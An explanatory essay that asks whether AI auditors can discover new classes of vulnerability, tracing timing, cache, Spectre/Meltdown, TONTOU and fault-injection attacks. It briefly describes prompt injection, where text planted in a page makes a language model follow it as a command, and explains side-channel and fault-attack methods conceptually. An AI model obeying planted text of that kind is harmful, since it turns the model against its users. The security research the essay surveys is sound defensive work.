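# Can AI auditors discover new classes of vulnerability, or only new instances of known ones?

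## What counts as a new class of vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone violate a system's security guarantees, such as the secrecy of customer data. Auditors search for vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them before attackers exploit them. Auditors used to be people with some automated tools, but now an auditor may be an LLM agent, a large language model that uses tools, runs code and acts on the results over many steps. According to the review *SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), where SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", such agents were already finding, confirming and patching flaws in real software without human help before the restricted frontier models of 2026. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026.

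Most vulnerabilities are new instances of classes that defenders already know. Occasionally someone finds a class that nobody was defending against. This can leave a whole generation of products open to attack at once, and fixing them takes more than the one patch that a single bug needs. Whether AI auditors can discover such a class depends partly on what "new class" means, and people in the field use the phrase loosely.

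A customer of an online shop notices that her order number appears in the web address, changes a digit, and sees a stranger's purchases and home address. The software checked that she had logged in but not that the order was hers. Two public catalogues, both maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, would record this mistake differently. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) lists individual flaws in particular products, so the flaw in this shop's software would receive its own number. Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists kinds of mistake, in this case failing to check that a user is allowed to see the record she requests. *SEEK* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, describes the two as complementary views of abstract types and their concrete occurrences. CVE is much larger. It began in 1999 with 321 entries and held 124,000 twenty years later, according to The Daily Swig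 (2019), while CWE, which dates from 2006, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

### Instance, technique, class

Discoveries come in three grades, and the buffer overflow, one of the oldest flaws in computing, illustrates all three. It occurs when a program copies incoming data into a fixed-size block of memory, called a buffer, without checking that the data fits. Any excess data overwrites adjacent memory, and an attacker who controls the excess may be able to take over the program.

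An *instance* is one such flaw in one product. The Pangu jailbreak of 2016, a tool for removing Apple's restrictions from iPhones, used a buffer overflow in the component that manages the screen's memory. Apple later had to repair another overflow in the same component. Stone (2022) of Google's Project Zero, a team that studies previously unknown flaws, explained that the repair checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Fixing an instance, even properly, protects only that component.

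A *technique* is a new way of triggering or using a known kind of flaw, reusable across products. FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through Apple's messaging service that needed no click from the victim, marks where this grade begins. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, called the underlying flaw a classic integer overflow, an arithmetic error in which a number outgrows the space reserved for it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* describes how that error can lead to a buffer overflow, when the program miscalculates how much memory to reserve. Both the error and this consequence were already known, yet Stone's colleagues ranked the exploit, the attackers' method of using the flaw, among the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. Its originality lay in how it used the flaw, though how far the method carries over to other products is a separate question.

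A *vulnerability class* is a family of flaws that share one broken assumption, occur in independently built systems and need a common defence. Buffer overflows are a class. Programmers working independently on browsers, phones and operating systems have assumed that data will fit in the space set aside for it. The common defence is to have the programming language check every write. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) points out that such a defence can require years of expensive rewriting, but also removes bugs nobody has found yet.

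None of this settles when a class is *new*. The working test adopted here, which is not an industry standard, has three conditions:

- The flaw rests on an assumption that nobody had exploited before.
- It appears in systems that different people built independently. Otherwise it is one team's mistake.
- Existing defences do not cover it. If they did, defenders would lose little by never having heard of it.

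Spectre, the 2018 attack on work that processors do ahead of time and then discard, meets all of these conditions. FORCEDENTRY's integer overflow does not, because attackers had already exploited the assumption it relies on for years.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker plants text in a web page or document, and a language model that reads the page follows the text as a command. MITRE gave this its own entry in 2024, titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The wording follows much older entries for injection flaws, in which a program mistakes data for instructions. On that reading, the assumption is old. But the traditional remedy, neutralising the special characters that mark a command, is of little use when any ordinary sentence can serve as one. So prompt injection meets the conditions on independence and defences, but people can reasonably disagree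 about whether the assumption is new.

### Why the boundary is disputed

CWE cannot settle such disagreements because it ranks weaknesses by how abstractly they are described, not by how original their discovery was. Its four levels, from most to least abstract, are *pillar*, *class*, *base* and *variant*. "Incorrect Calculation" is a pillar. "Uncontrolled Resource Consumption" is a class, in CWE's narrower sense of the word. Path traversal, in which a request for a file escapes the folder meant to contain it, is a base. The headings near the top are so broad that almost any flaw fits under one, however surprising it was when it appeared. For example, a leak through an unsuspected property of a processor is still an exposure of information.

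The people who assign CVE records to CWE entries sometimes use the broad levels of the hierarchy, called classes and pillars. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) recommends the two most specific levels wherever possible, but about 15% of the assignments to that year's 25 leading weaknesses went to classes or pillars. Among the next fifteen weaknesses, the class-level share was 38% (MITRE, 2025). The choice of level can greatly change a count. Improper privilege management had 219 CVE records of its own in the 2025 data, and would have had 633 if MITRE had included the more specific entries beneath it. *Unsafe and Unused?* (2026), a study of open-source code, notes that many CWE entries break the hierarchy's ordering.

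Other experts divide vulnerabilities into classes differently. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2026) counted 31 distinct classes in generative AI systems alone. Another team might have counted ten or a hundred, depending on how broadly it defined a class.

Incentives also affect what gets called a new class. A researcher who finds a clever variant gains more attention by announcing a new class, and so does a company selling the AI system that found it. The vendor of the affected product has the opposite motive, since "a known issue" sounds less alarming to customers. This is a reason to apply the test to a finding's technical content rather than its label.

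### What a search can register

Every automated search needs a test, called the *oracle*, to decide whether something has gone wrong. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) defines it as a program that determines whether a given run violates a specific security policy. For early tools, the policy was that the program should not crash. A tool with that policy will miss the flaw in the online shop, because when the customer changes the digit, the shop promptly returns a well-formed page without any error.

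*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that a tool may trigger an attack that gives a user forbidden privileges without detecting it, so any statistical guarantee from testing holds only for the kinds of flaw the oracle can detect. Most oracles are crude, and *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) found that only two of the twelve feedback-driven systems it examined had oracles specific to security. One of the two, Securify, relies on patterns that encode known vulnerability classes.

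Testers can look for more than memory errors, but other flaws have no uniform visible symptom, so the user usually has to define the oracle for each target, as *A Survey of Protocol Fuzzing* (2024) explains. Another option is to give the same input to two implementations of one standard and treat any disagreement as suspicious. Hardware testers do something similar when they compare a chip design with a reference model, one of the methods covered in *SoK: You Find What You Seek* (2026). With comparison, nobody needs to name the flaw in advance. But two implementations that rest on the same false assumption will agree with each other, so comparison will miss the flaw. This limits its use for finding new classes, because a shared false assumption is what makes a class.

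This limit affects the main kinds of automated auditor differently. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, often keeping those that reach new parts of the code, and reports whatever its oracle flags. A *static analyser* reads the code without running it and looks for patterns defined by rules that people wrote, which serve as its oracle. One such pattern is a path by which a stranger's input reaches a sensitive operation unchecked.

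An LLM agent works more like a human auditor. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes how it forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong, chooses a tool to test it, and revises the hypothesis based on the result. The paper also cites a success rate of 84.5% for one such agent on CyberGym, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce real vulnerabilities. Reproducing a known flaw tests skill, but has no bearing on originality. More importantly, an agent can read the shop's code, infer that orders are supposed to be private, and write its own check that they are. The oracle then depends partly on judgement. When the agent only operates older tools, it inherits their limits, and CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* notes that even an AI-driven fuzzer can find only specific types of vulnerability.

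### How often new classes appear

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also observes that most security issues discovered each year are variants or instances of earlier patterns, and that discovering a novel class is uncommon. This applies to human work as much as machine work, so a low count of new classes from AI means little unless we know how often people find new classes.

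CSET gives no figure, and the available figures are indirect. Stone's review for 2021 covered 58 zero-days, flaws that attackers were using before the vendor had a fix. Only two stood out as novel: FORCEDENTRY's main exploit and a companion that escaped the phone's protective sandbox using only logic errors. Neither was a new class by the test above. Google Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) found that 6 of 24 were closely related to flaws already public, and some had needed a change of only a line or two of code. Both reviews count only attacks that somebody caught, and attackers have no reason to develop new methods while old ones work. The counts therefore show that attackers needed little novelty, but they are much weaker evidence of how much anyone could produce.

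*Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) reports that 130 weaknesses account for the vast majority of more than 227,000 known vulnerabilities. But according to MITRE, the US National Vulnerability Database commonly classifies vulnerabilities using a simplified list of exactly 130 weaknesses. The concentration is surely real, though some of it probably comes from the limited number of categories on that list.

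Another approach is to track the growth of CWE. LimberDuck's *CWE*, an independent tally of MITRE's data, counts 533 weaknesses dating from 2006 and 138 from the following three years. After that, most years added between 4 and 20, but 2018 added 94 and 2020 added 95. Much of the 2020 jump came from MITRE opening the list to hardware that year. MITRE's *News & Events* (2020) records 20 hardware entries in the December release alone. MITRE names Spectre among the reasons for including hardware, so the catalogue trailed that discovery by two years. An addition also need not be a new discovery. One of three in a 2025 release was "Reliance on HTTP instead of HTTPS", the use of an unencrypted web connection, which engineers had known to be dangerous for decades. A release in April 2026 added no weaknesses, and the one in October added 16.

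Even so, the tally allows a rough calculation. CWE gained 23 weaknesses from 2021 to 2023, while around 25,000 vulnerabilities came to light each year. That is about one new entry for every 3,300 vulnerabilities. If we generously count each entry as a new class and assume that such discoveries arrive at random, an AI auditor as original as the whole human field would have about a 74% chance of producing no new class in its first 1,000 findings. It would need nearly 10,000 findings before that chance fell to 5%. True classes are almost certainly rarer than CWE entries, which would push the number higher.

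Percentages can also understate the discovery of new classes. If AI doubles the supply of ordinary bugs, the share of discoveries that are new classes will halve even if people and machines keep finding new classes at the same rate. Little research has aimed at novelty. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) classed 32% of the papers it surveyed under vulnerability detection and 4% under the discovery of zero-days, and a zero-day is normally an unreported instance rather than a new class.

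### What AI auditors might be able to do

Sceptics argue that language models only recombine patterns from their training data. CSET reports this as a common criticism, and adds that the supposed limitation can be a strength when hunting for variants of known vulnerabilities. If the sceptics are right, more computing power should help models find more instances of known classes, and perhaps some new techniques, but no new classes.

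Human researchers also recombine known ideas. The security blogger devansh, in *On LLMs and vulnerability research*, argues that many bugs that feel new are familiar ideas interacting in an unusual place. On this view, relying on recombination does not in itself keep AI auditors below human level, and a finding should be judged without regard to how its ingredients were combined. But devansh concedes that models do far better when a person supplies a threat model, which states what an attacker can see and do, and indicates which assumptions matter. If a person names the suspect assumption and the agent confirms that it fails, the person deserves a good part of the credit for the discovery.

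Another position is that AI can discover new classes of vulnerability where an automated oracle can check its ideas easily and reliably. If so, progress should come earlier in cryptography, where a program can verify that a recovered key is correct, than in systems whose security guarantees nobody has written down. However, a new class may require a new oracle. For example, someone had to think of measuring how long a computation takes before any search could detect secrets leaking through its timing.

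## How timing, power and speculative-execution attacks were discovered

The idea that a computer's timing can reveal secrets goes back at least to 1973, when Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre published *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. The paper describes a customer who gives private data to a rented program and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson listed ways it could. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or encode a few bits in the bill. It could also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine could recover the message by measuring changes in the system's performance.

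Lampson credited the last example to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. Lampson called such leaks *covert channels*, because nobody intended them to carry information, and doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. He thought the operating system could block the ones he knew of, for instance by slowing the rented program down, but that this might greatly reduce performance. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that the performance loss seemed unreasonable, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. So by the mid-1970s specialists knew about the leak and had a reason to leave it open.

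### Kocher's timing and power attacks

Lampson's rented program leaks on purpose, but in 1996 the American cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that programs can also leak secrets by accident. His targets included RSA and Diffie–Hellman, two cryptographic methods that raise a number to a secret power. Software did this in many small steps, and the time they took depended partly on the secret. An attacker who timed enough operations could guess the secret a piece at a time and keep the guesses that fitted the timings.

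Three years later Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that keys could also be extracted from a chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the data it is processing. A single measurement is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over many measurements, and a correct guess about part of the key then matches the variation that remains. They called the method differential power analysis. Other researchers later extracted keys from electromagnetic radiation and sound, as Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018) recount in *Spectre Attacks*. All of these attacks use *side channels*, which leak information through a computation's timing or physical effects instead of its intended output.

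Side channels easily meet the test for a new class of vulnerability. Cryptographers had mostly assumed that an attacker sees only the inputs and outputs of a computation. Many teams had built products on that assumption, and a mathematically stronger cipher was no defence, because the attacks don't rely on weaknesses in the mathematics.

The ingredients for the timing attack existed almost twenty years before it was discovered. RSA and Diffie–Hellman date from the late 1970s, and beyond that an attacker needed little more than a clock and some statistics. Lampson's note had been in print even longer, but it concerned a program that cooperates with the spy. Someone still had to realize that the victim's own software could play that role without being tampered with.

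### Cache attacks

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data. Reading from the fastest cache takes around 5 clock cycles, while reading from main memory takes around 200. Programs on the same processor often share a cache, so one program can work out what another has been reading by timing its own reads.

Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentions that Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, had found a paper from the early 1990s that warned of the danger of fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. These boundaries separate what ordinary programs may read from what only the operating system may read. The description fits a 1995 paper by Olin Sibert, Phillip Porras and Robert Lindell on security pitfalls in Intel's 80x86 processors, though that is slightly later than the date Hackaday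 gives.

Researchers published a cluster of attacks on encryption about a decade later. Yukiyasu Tsunoo and colleagues attacked the DES cipher through the cache in 2003. Daniel Bernstein and Colin Percival each published a cache attack in 2005, and Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer followed in 2006 with attacks on AES, the cipher that had replaced DES. In 2007 Onur Acıiçmez and colleagues recovered keys through the *branch predictor*, the part of a processor that predicts which way a program will go next.

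Cache attacks are less clearly a new class than Kocher's work. The case for a new class is that they affected ciphers and processors from different designers, and giving each program its own private memory did not stop them. But the assumption they broke may be the same one Kocher broke, that attackers see only outputs, or a separate one, that programs on one processor cannot observe each other. If it was the separate one, Lampson and Fraser had doubted it thirty years earlier, but nobody had turned that doubt into an attack on a program that wasn't cooperating with the attacker.

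Chip makers did not redesign their products in response to these leaks. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues write in *Meltdown* that industry and researchers had accepted them as a necessary evil of efficient computing. Developers of cryptographic software had to protect their own code instead.

### How discarded work leaves traces

Spectre and Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, made the cache leak much more serious. Both depend on the way modern processors work ahead. When a program's next step depends on a value still arriving from main memory, waiting could waste several hundred cycles, so the processor predicts the step and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor restores its saved state and discards the results. This discarded work is called *transient execution*. Because the program's official results are correct either way, engineers assumed that wrong predictions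 did not affect security.

But restoring the saved state does not restore the cache. Suppose the discarded work read a secret byte, then used its value to choose which of 256 places in memory to read next. The processor discards the byte, but a copy of what it read from the chosen place stays in the cache. An attacker who times a read from each of the 256 places will find one that is unusually fast, and its position gives the value of the byte. In a demonstration by Lipp and colleagues, the value was 84, and only place 84 was fast to read.

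The two attacks differ in how the secret gets into the discarded work. In Spectre, the attacker gives the branch predictor a misleading history, so the processor runs the victim's own code in a way the program's logic forbids. It may, for example, run past a check that is about to reject a request. The attacker has to tailor Spectre to the victim's software. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the attack on processors from Intel, AMD and two makers of ARM-based phone chips.

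Meltdown needs no such tailoring. It targets the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which ordinary programs are not allowed to read. On vulnerable chips, a program could request kernel memory anyway, and the processor would fetch the data and compute with it before blocking the access. The kernel typically has access to all of the machine's physical memory, so an attacker could also read other people's data, at up to 503 kilobytes a second. Lipp and colleagues made the attack work on several Intel processors and one from Samsung, but not on AMD's.

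The researchers who discovered Spectre and Meltdown did not agree on how to count the vulnerabilities. Horn (2018), of Google's Project Zero, listed three variants, while the other discoverers grouped them into two types, as Communications of the ACM explains. Spectre and Meltdown could be counted as one class because both exploit the assumption that work the processor discards is harmless, or as two because they need different defences.

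### Fogh's negative result

Anders Fogh publicly came close to discovering Meltdown months before it was announced. He analysed malware and responded to security incidents for the German company G DATA Advanced Analytics, and did most of his processor research in the evenings. In August 2016, he and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology gave a conference talk, *Using Undocumented CPU Behaviour to See into Kernel Mode and Break KASLR* (Fogh and Gruss, 2016), on how an instruction for fetching data early reveals the kernel's location in memory. Operating systems randomise that location to make other attacks harder.

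Fogh was also looking for new covert channels, and the work frustrated him so much that he wrote a program to search for them automatically. He made the connection to speculative execution around the end of 2016, while preparing a talk about that program (Fogh 2018, *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*). The program did not find Meltdown, but it got him thinking about the part of the processor that Meltdown exploits.

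In March 2017 Fogh visited Graz and pitched the idea to Gruss and two colleagues. Gruss, Michael Schwarz and Fogh were very sceptical, and everyone was busy, so they agreed to finish their existing project first. Fogh returned to the idea in July, when an injury to his climbing partner gave him free evenings.

*Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017), published on 28 July 2017, reported a test on one Intel laptop processor. The processor kept working ahead after a program made a forbidden read, and this work left a measurable trace in the cache. But the forbidden read seemed to return a zero instead of the kernel's data, so there was no secret to recover. Fogh called the experiment a failure, but warned that he had opened a "Pandora's box" because discarded work was observable and continued past the boundary that protects the kernel.

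Fogh was a competent researcher with the right hypothesis and the right kind of chip, but he still got the wrong answer from one version of the test. Lipp and colleagues found that Meltdown affects Intel designs going back to 2010, including the generation he tested. Fogh later attributed his negative result to having simplified the experiment as far as he could.

### Four reports within months

Jann Horn, then 22, had already found both flaws. Taipei Times (2018) dates his discovery to April 2017, and he reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June, eight weeks before Fogh's post. Fogh stresses that Horn had not seen his work by then. Kocher found Spectre independently, and he and his co-authors learned only after reporting it that their work overlapped with Project Zero's. Werner Haas and Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus Technology found Meltdown, as did the Graz group, including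 Gruss and Schwarz, who had doubted Fogh's idea in March.

According to a Wired article by Andy Greenberg, which Gruber (2018) quotes, Intel took a week to answer the Graz researchers' report and then told them they were the fourth to report the new class of attack, all within months. Kocher told Greenberg that the timing of the reports was, as far as he could tell, "a crazy coincidence".

The Graz group had also built a defence against Meltdown before knowing that Meltdown existed. Operating systems used to include the kernel in every program's memory map for speed, and marked that part as forbidden. Several researchers had shown that a program could locate the kernel by timing its attempts to reach it. On 4 May 2017 Gruss (2017) sent Linux developers a patch called KAISER, which removed nearly all of the kernel from the map while ordinary programs ran. A second team proposed a similar defence,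 LAZARUS, at about the same time. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) notes that KAISER was meant to hide the kernel's location. It also stops most of Meltdown, because a program cannot read memory that is missing from its map, but it does not protect against Spectre.

KAISER makes it harder to treat the discoveries as fully independent. Horn (2017) replied to Gruss's message the day after it appeared, when, by the Taipei Times's dating, he already knew about the flaws. Later that year the Graz group wondered why large companies were working so hard to get KAISER into Linux. The Taipei Times reports that the only explanation Schwarz and his colleagues could think of was that the companies were quietly fixing something much bigger than a leak of the kernel's location. Nobody had told them what it was, but they had good reason to think there was something to find.

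### Were the ingredients already public?

Fogh compares processor research to mapping an unknown country. Researchers all start from the same published map, so they see the same frontier and tend to set off in the same direction. By his account, known results surrounded Meltdown on all sides by the end of 2016. *Practical Timing Side Channel Attacks Against Kernel Space ASLR* (Hund, Willems and Holz, 2013) provided one of them. It timed forbidden reads and showed that the processor carried out much of each read before blocking it.

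| What researchers could already read | Published |
|---|---|
| A method for running instructions out of order | 1967 |
| Attacks that spy on another program through the cache | 2003–2006 |
| Forbidden reads whose timing reveals the kernel's layout | 2013 |
| A precise test of whether a given piece of memory is in the cache | 2014 |
| Further evidence that processors do needless work before refusing a read | 2016 |
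| A leak of memory locations through the branch predictor | 2016 |

Researchers in this field also often worked on the same problems independently. Fogh and Gruss became friends in 2015 and 2016 because they kept finding that they were working on the same thing, including ways to trigger Rowhammer, a memory fault, from a web page. After Spectre, two groups independently found the next set of Intel flaws, according to a Wired report quoted in *Meltdown Redux* (pbokelly, 2019). This record makes it seem more likely that the four reports in one year came from a small group of researchers reading the same papers than from coincidence.

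The discovery was not easy, but researchers seem to have lacked time and willingness to test an unlikely idea more than they lacked knowledge. Meltdown required only a processor that works ahead and a way to spy through the cache, and researchers had both by 2006 at the latest. The papers from 2013 to 2016 mainly supplied better tools and a reason to be suspicious. Fogh thinks that even then, most people in the field did not believe such a bug existed.

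The number of teams also overstates how widely the ability was spread. Kocher, who found Spectre, had also worked on the 1996 timing attack and the 1999 power attack. One of his Spectre co-authors, Yuval Yarom, had helped devise the 2014 cache test in the table. Gruss, Schwarz and Fogh had worked together, talked at conferences and shared drafts. At most a few dozen specialists had the ability, and probably fewer.

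This history is mildly encouraging for AI auditors. A language model trained on the published literature in 2016 would have had the same research to work from as Horn, and it would not have had to wait for free time to run the experiment. Checking an answer is also simple, because a tester can put a known value in protected memory and see whether an unprivileged program can recover it. But the model would still have had to choose this idea from the many unlikely ones the same literature suggests, and to persist after a result like Fogh's. Nobody knows how many other promising ideas researchers explored in those years without finding anything, because people seldom publish negative results.

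Researchers found further attacks more easily once the class was known. Schneier (2018), in *More Spectre/Meltdown-Like Attacks*, noted that they had found several variants that year and then seven more in a single systematic study.

### TONTOU: the gap between clearing and using a predictor

Since 2018, chip makers and operating-system developers have added many defences against the form of Spectre that misleads the branch predictor about where a program will jump next. Most of these defences clear the predictor or isolate part of it, so that anything an attacker planted there can no longer influence the kernel. In August 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT presented a way around them in *TONTOU*, short for "time of neutralisation to time of use". The processor cannot clear the predictor and use it at the same instant, so there is always a gap, and *TONTOU* showed that an attacker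 can get the predictor contaminated again during that gap.

Trujillo and Yan's method relies on interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause its current work to deal with a timer, a key press or a network packet. Linux lets ordinary programs set very precise timers, so they set one to go off inside the gap. Handling the interrupt left the predictor in a harmful state. On one AMD design the gap was only two instructions long. They slowed the processor down at that point, and between 5% and 12% of their interrupts landed in the gap.

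The researchers tested four processors with the default defences on and caused wrong predictions in the kernel on three of them, an AMD Zen 2 and two Intel processors. On the Zen 2, they built a complete attack that read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes a second with about 92% accuracy. It located the file holding the system's password hashes in five of ten attempts. They did not demonstrate a complete leak on Intel, though they told The Hacker News (2026) that they believe one is possible.

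Trujillo and Yan call TONTOU a class of attacks, but the vendors describe it more narrowly. In *TONTOU* (2026), Intel says the behaviour is related to attacks it had already documented and that its existing guidance covers it. But The Hacker News found no mention of interrupts in that guidance. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) associates the problem with the way Linux implements one defence. AMD engineers had written a fix for Linux, dated 2 June.

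By the test used here, TONTOU is not a new class, mainly because earlier attacks had already broken designers' assumption that nothing hostile could affect the predictor during the gap. Trujillo and Yan themselves count earlier attacks as examples of TONTOU, including Inception, which Trujillo published with two colleagues in 2023, and some of the attacks in a 2025 paper, *Training Solo*. The general pattern is older still. Programmers have long known about flaws in which software checks something and an attacker changes it before the software uses it, and Trujillo and Yan point out the resemblance. Their use of interrupts, which designers had treated as a source of harmless noise, does seem new.

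The evidence on independence is fairly good, since AMD and Intel built different defences and both let wrong predictions through, although only one machine leaked data. The result on defences is mixed, because the standard protections failed but no common replacement is obvious. Clearing the predictor a second time after each interrupt looks workable on AMD's chips but could make the attack more reliable on Intel's, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses*. Interrupt injection, as the researchers call their method, is therefore best described as a new technique, and TONTOU as a useful name for a family of attacks within the Spectre class. A year earlier, Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi's *Branch Privilege Injection* had announced a class of its own, in which the predictor's delayed updates defeat the same kind of protection.

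Neither Trujillo and Yan nor MIT News credits AI with any part in the discovery. The two researchers began by comparing defences that looked unrelated, and realised that most cleared or isolated the predictor and so shared a weakness. An LLM agent could plausibly do that comparison, since much of the material is in papers and public documentation. The rest of the work was experimental. The researchers had to find out how often a timer could hit a gap of a few bytes on four machines, and why a protection that worked on one generation of Intel chips failed on another.

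## How fault-injection attacks were discovered

In a *fault-injection* attack, the attacker deliberately makes hardware compute wrongly to defeat a protection or reveal a secret. Timing attacks and Spectre, by contrast, read secrets from hardware that is working as designed. Engineers had known for decades that chips make errors, but had mostly treated them as a reliability problem. People usually discovered fault-injection attacks by realizing that a familiar defect could help an attacker.

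### Radiation and soft errors

Rauch recounts in *Terrestrial Radiation Induced Soft Errors in Integrated Circuits* that a memory chip Intel had introduced in 1974 began to fail at random in the late 1970s. Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel explained the failures in 1978. Traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging gave off alpha particles, which released electric charge inside the chip, and enough charge could turn a stored 1 into a 0 or the reverse. Engineers call this a soft error because it doesn't damage the chip.

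Staff at Los Alamos had already seen such errors on another machine, a Cray-1 supercomputer that stored extra bits to check its data. They logged 152 memory errors in six months of 1976, but no one knew the cause. *First Record of Single Event Upset on the Ground* (2023) attributes the errors to neutrons from the atmosphere.

Manufacturers responded with cleaner packaging, and more expensive computers used codes that detect or correct wrong bits. These measures suited accidental errors, which are rare and random, but an attacker can wait for a useful error or cause one.

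### How one wrong signature reveals an RSA key

In September 1996 the American research company Bellcore announced that errors could expose the secret keys in smart cards. Bellcore's *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (1996) called the work "a new threat model". The research appeared at a conference the following year. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (2001) gave an expanded account in *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations*. They showed that a single faulty RSA signature can be enough to recover the key.

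An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Their product *N* is public, and anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* can work out the private key. To sign a message, written as a number *m*, a device raises *m* to a secret power *d* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power *e* and dividing by *N*, which should leave a remainder of *m*.

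Most devices save time by doing the signing calculation in two halves, one using *p* and the other using *q*, and then combining the results. This is about four times faster, but it also makes the attack possible. A toy example has *p* = 5, *q* = 11 and *N* = 55, with *e* = 3, *d* = 7 and the message 2:

1. The device needs 2⁷, which is 128. Dividing by 5 leaves 3, and dividing by 11 leaves 7.
2. The only number below 55 that leaves both of those remainders is 18, so 18 is the signature. It passes the check, because 18³ is 5,832, which leaves 2 when divided by 55.
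3. Now suppose that one bit flips in the first half, so that the 3 (11 in binary) becomes a 1 (01 in binary). The device combines 1 and 7 and outputs 51.
4. The fault did not touch the second half, so 51 and 18 still leave the same remainder when divided by 11. Their difference, 33, must therefore be a multiple of 11, but it is not a multiple of 5.
5. The largest number that divides both 33 and 55 is 11, which is one of the secret primes.

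For a real key, splitting *N* directly takes an enormous amount of computing, but finding a common divisor is almost instant. Arjen Lenstra soon noticed that the attacker does not need the correct signature. In the example, 51³ leaves a remainder of 46 when divided by 55. Subtracting the message gives 44, and the largest number that divides both 44 and 55 is again 11.

The attack works with any number and kind of errors, as long as they affect only one half of the computation. Boneh and colleagues also showed how to break RSA without the shortcut, using about 1,000 faulty signatures, and an identification scheme, using about ten faults. They described these attacks as theoretical because they knew of no published experiment that had tried them on a physical device.

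The simplest defence Boneh and colleagues proposed was for the device to check each result before releasing it. Kaliski and Robshaw (1997) pointed out in *Comments on Some New Attacks on Cryptographic Devices* that this check takes little computation for RSA. Boneh and colleagues also remarked that designers of satellite computers, who already took great care to prevent errors, might not know their methods mattered to cryptography.

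### Pay-TV hackers got there first, in part

Paul Kocher, who had published his timing attack earlier that year, disputed that the idea was new. In *Fault-induced crypto attacks and the RISKS of press releases* (1996), he wrote that criminals and security evaluators were already using faults, and that a US government guideline had discussed the danger in 1981.

Anderson and Kuhn (1997) described one such method in *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices*. A brief disturbance, or *glitch*, in a smart card's clock or power supply can make its processor carry out the wrong instruction and, for instance, skip a check. Anderson and Kuhn credited the method to pay-TV card hackers, who had known about it for at least a year. They also criticised the new academic attacks for relying on single flipped bits, which nobody had shown how to produce in a real card. But they thought glitches were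 ideal for the RSA attack, because a card spends most of its signing time on the two halves of the calculation and almost any error will do.

Card makers had known about glitches for some time, and many cards contained circuits to detect them. Earlier attacks usually had to override the card's controls at a particular point. According to Kaliski and Robshaw, the Bellcore attack was new because it needed only a roughly timed error, since an attacker could work out the key from the wrong answer.

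Whether this was a new class depends on which broken assumption one counts. Pay-TV hackers had already broken the assumption that a chip runs its program correctly. Boneh and colleagues broke another, that a wrong answer is useless to an attacker. Their attacks worked on several independently designed schemes, and a glitch detector cannot stop errors caused by a design bug. On balance, their attacks qualify as a new class. The hackers' earlier discovery has no clear date or author because they had little reason to publish.

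### Differential fault analysis

Bellcore had said that its attack did not apply to secret-key ciphers such as DES, which do not use RSA's algebra. Just over three weeks later, in *A New Cryptanalytic Attack on DES*, Biham and Shamir (1996) announced a fault attack that did apply to them. They called it *differential fault analysis*.

The attacker has a device encrypt the same data twice, once normally and once with a fault. DES scrambles data in 16 rounds, and an error in one of the last few rounds has little time to spread, so the differences between the two outputs show roughly where the error occurred. The differences also depend on six-bit pieces of the key, so the attacker can try all 64 values of a piece and discard those that could not have produced them. One faulty output typically leaves about four candidates, and further faults narrow them down.

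Biham and Shamir needed fewer than 200 outputs to find 48 of the key's 56 bits, which left 256 possibilities to try. Much the same attack worked on triple DES, which has a far longer key. They tested the attack by simulating faults on a personal computer, so this step needed no laboratory.

Shamir and Biham had already developed differential cryptanalysis, which compares the encryptions of slightly different inputs, and faults gave them a new source of differences. By the test used here, their attack is a technique within the class that Bellcore had announced. By late November, IEEE Cipher (1996) already listed further fault attacks from Singapore and Cambridge.

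### Attacks with light and heat

Researchers discovered in the mid-1960s that laser light affects transistors much as radiation does, and began using lasers to test how chips would cope with radiation. In *Optical Fault Induction Attacks* (2002), Skorobogatov and Anderson reported that they could find nothing published on using light to control a chip. They opened the package of a common microcontroller, mounted a $30 second-hand camera flash on a microscope, and used it to set individual memory bits to 0 or 1.

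Skorobogatov and Anderson called this a new class of attacks. Existing chip defences were not enough to stop it, which supports their description. But the attack broke an assumption that earlier fault attacks had already broken, so here it counts as a technique rather than a new class. It did disprove the objection that nobody could flip a chosen bit.

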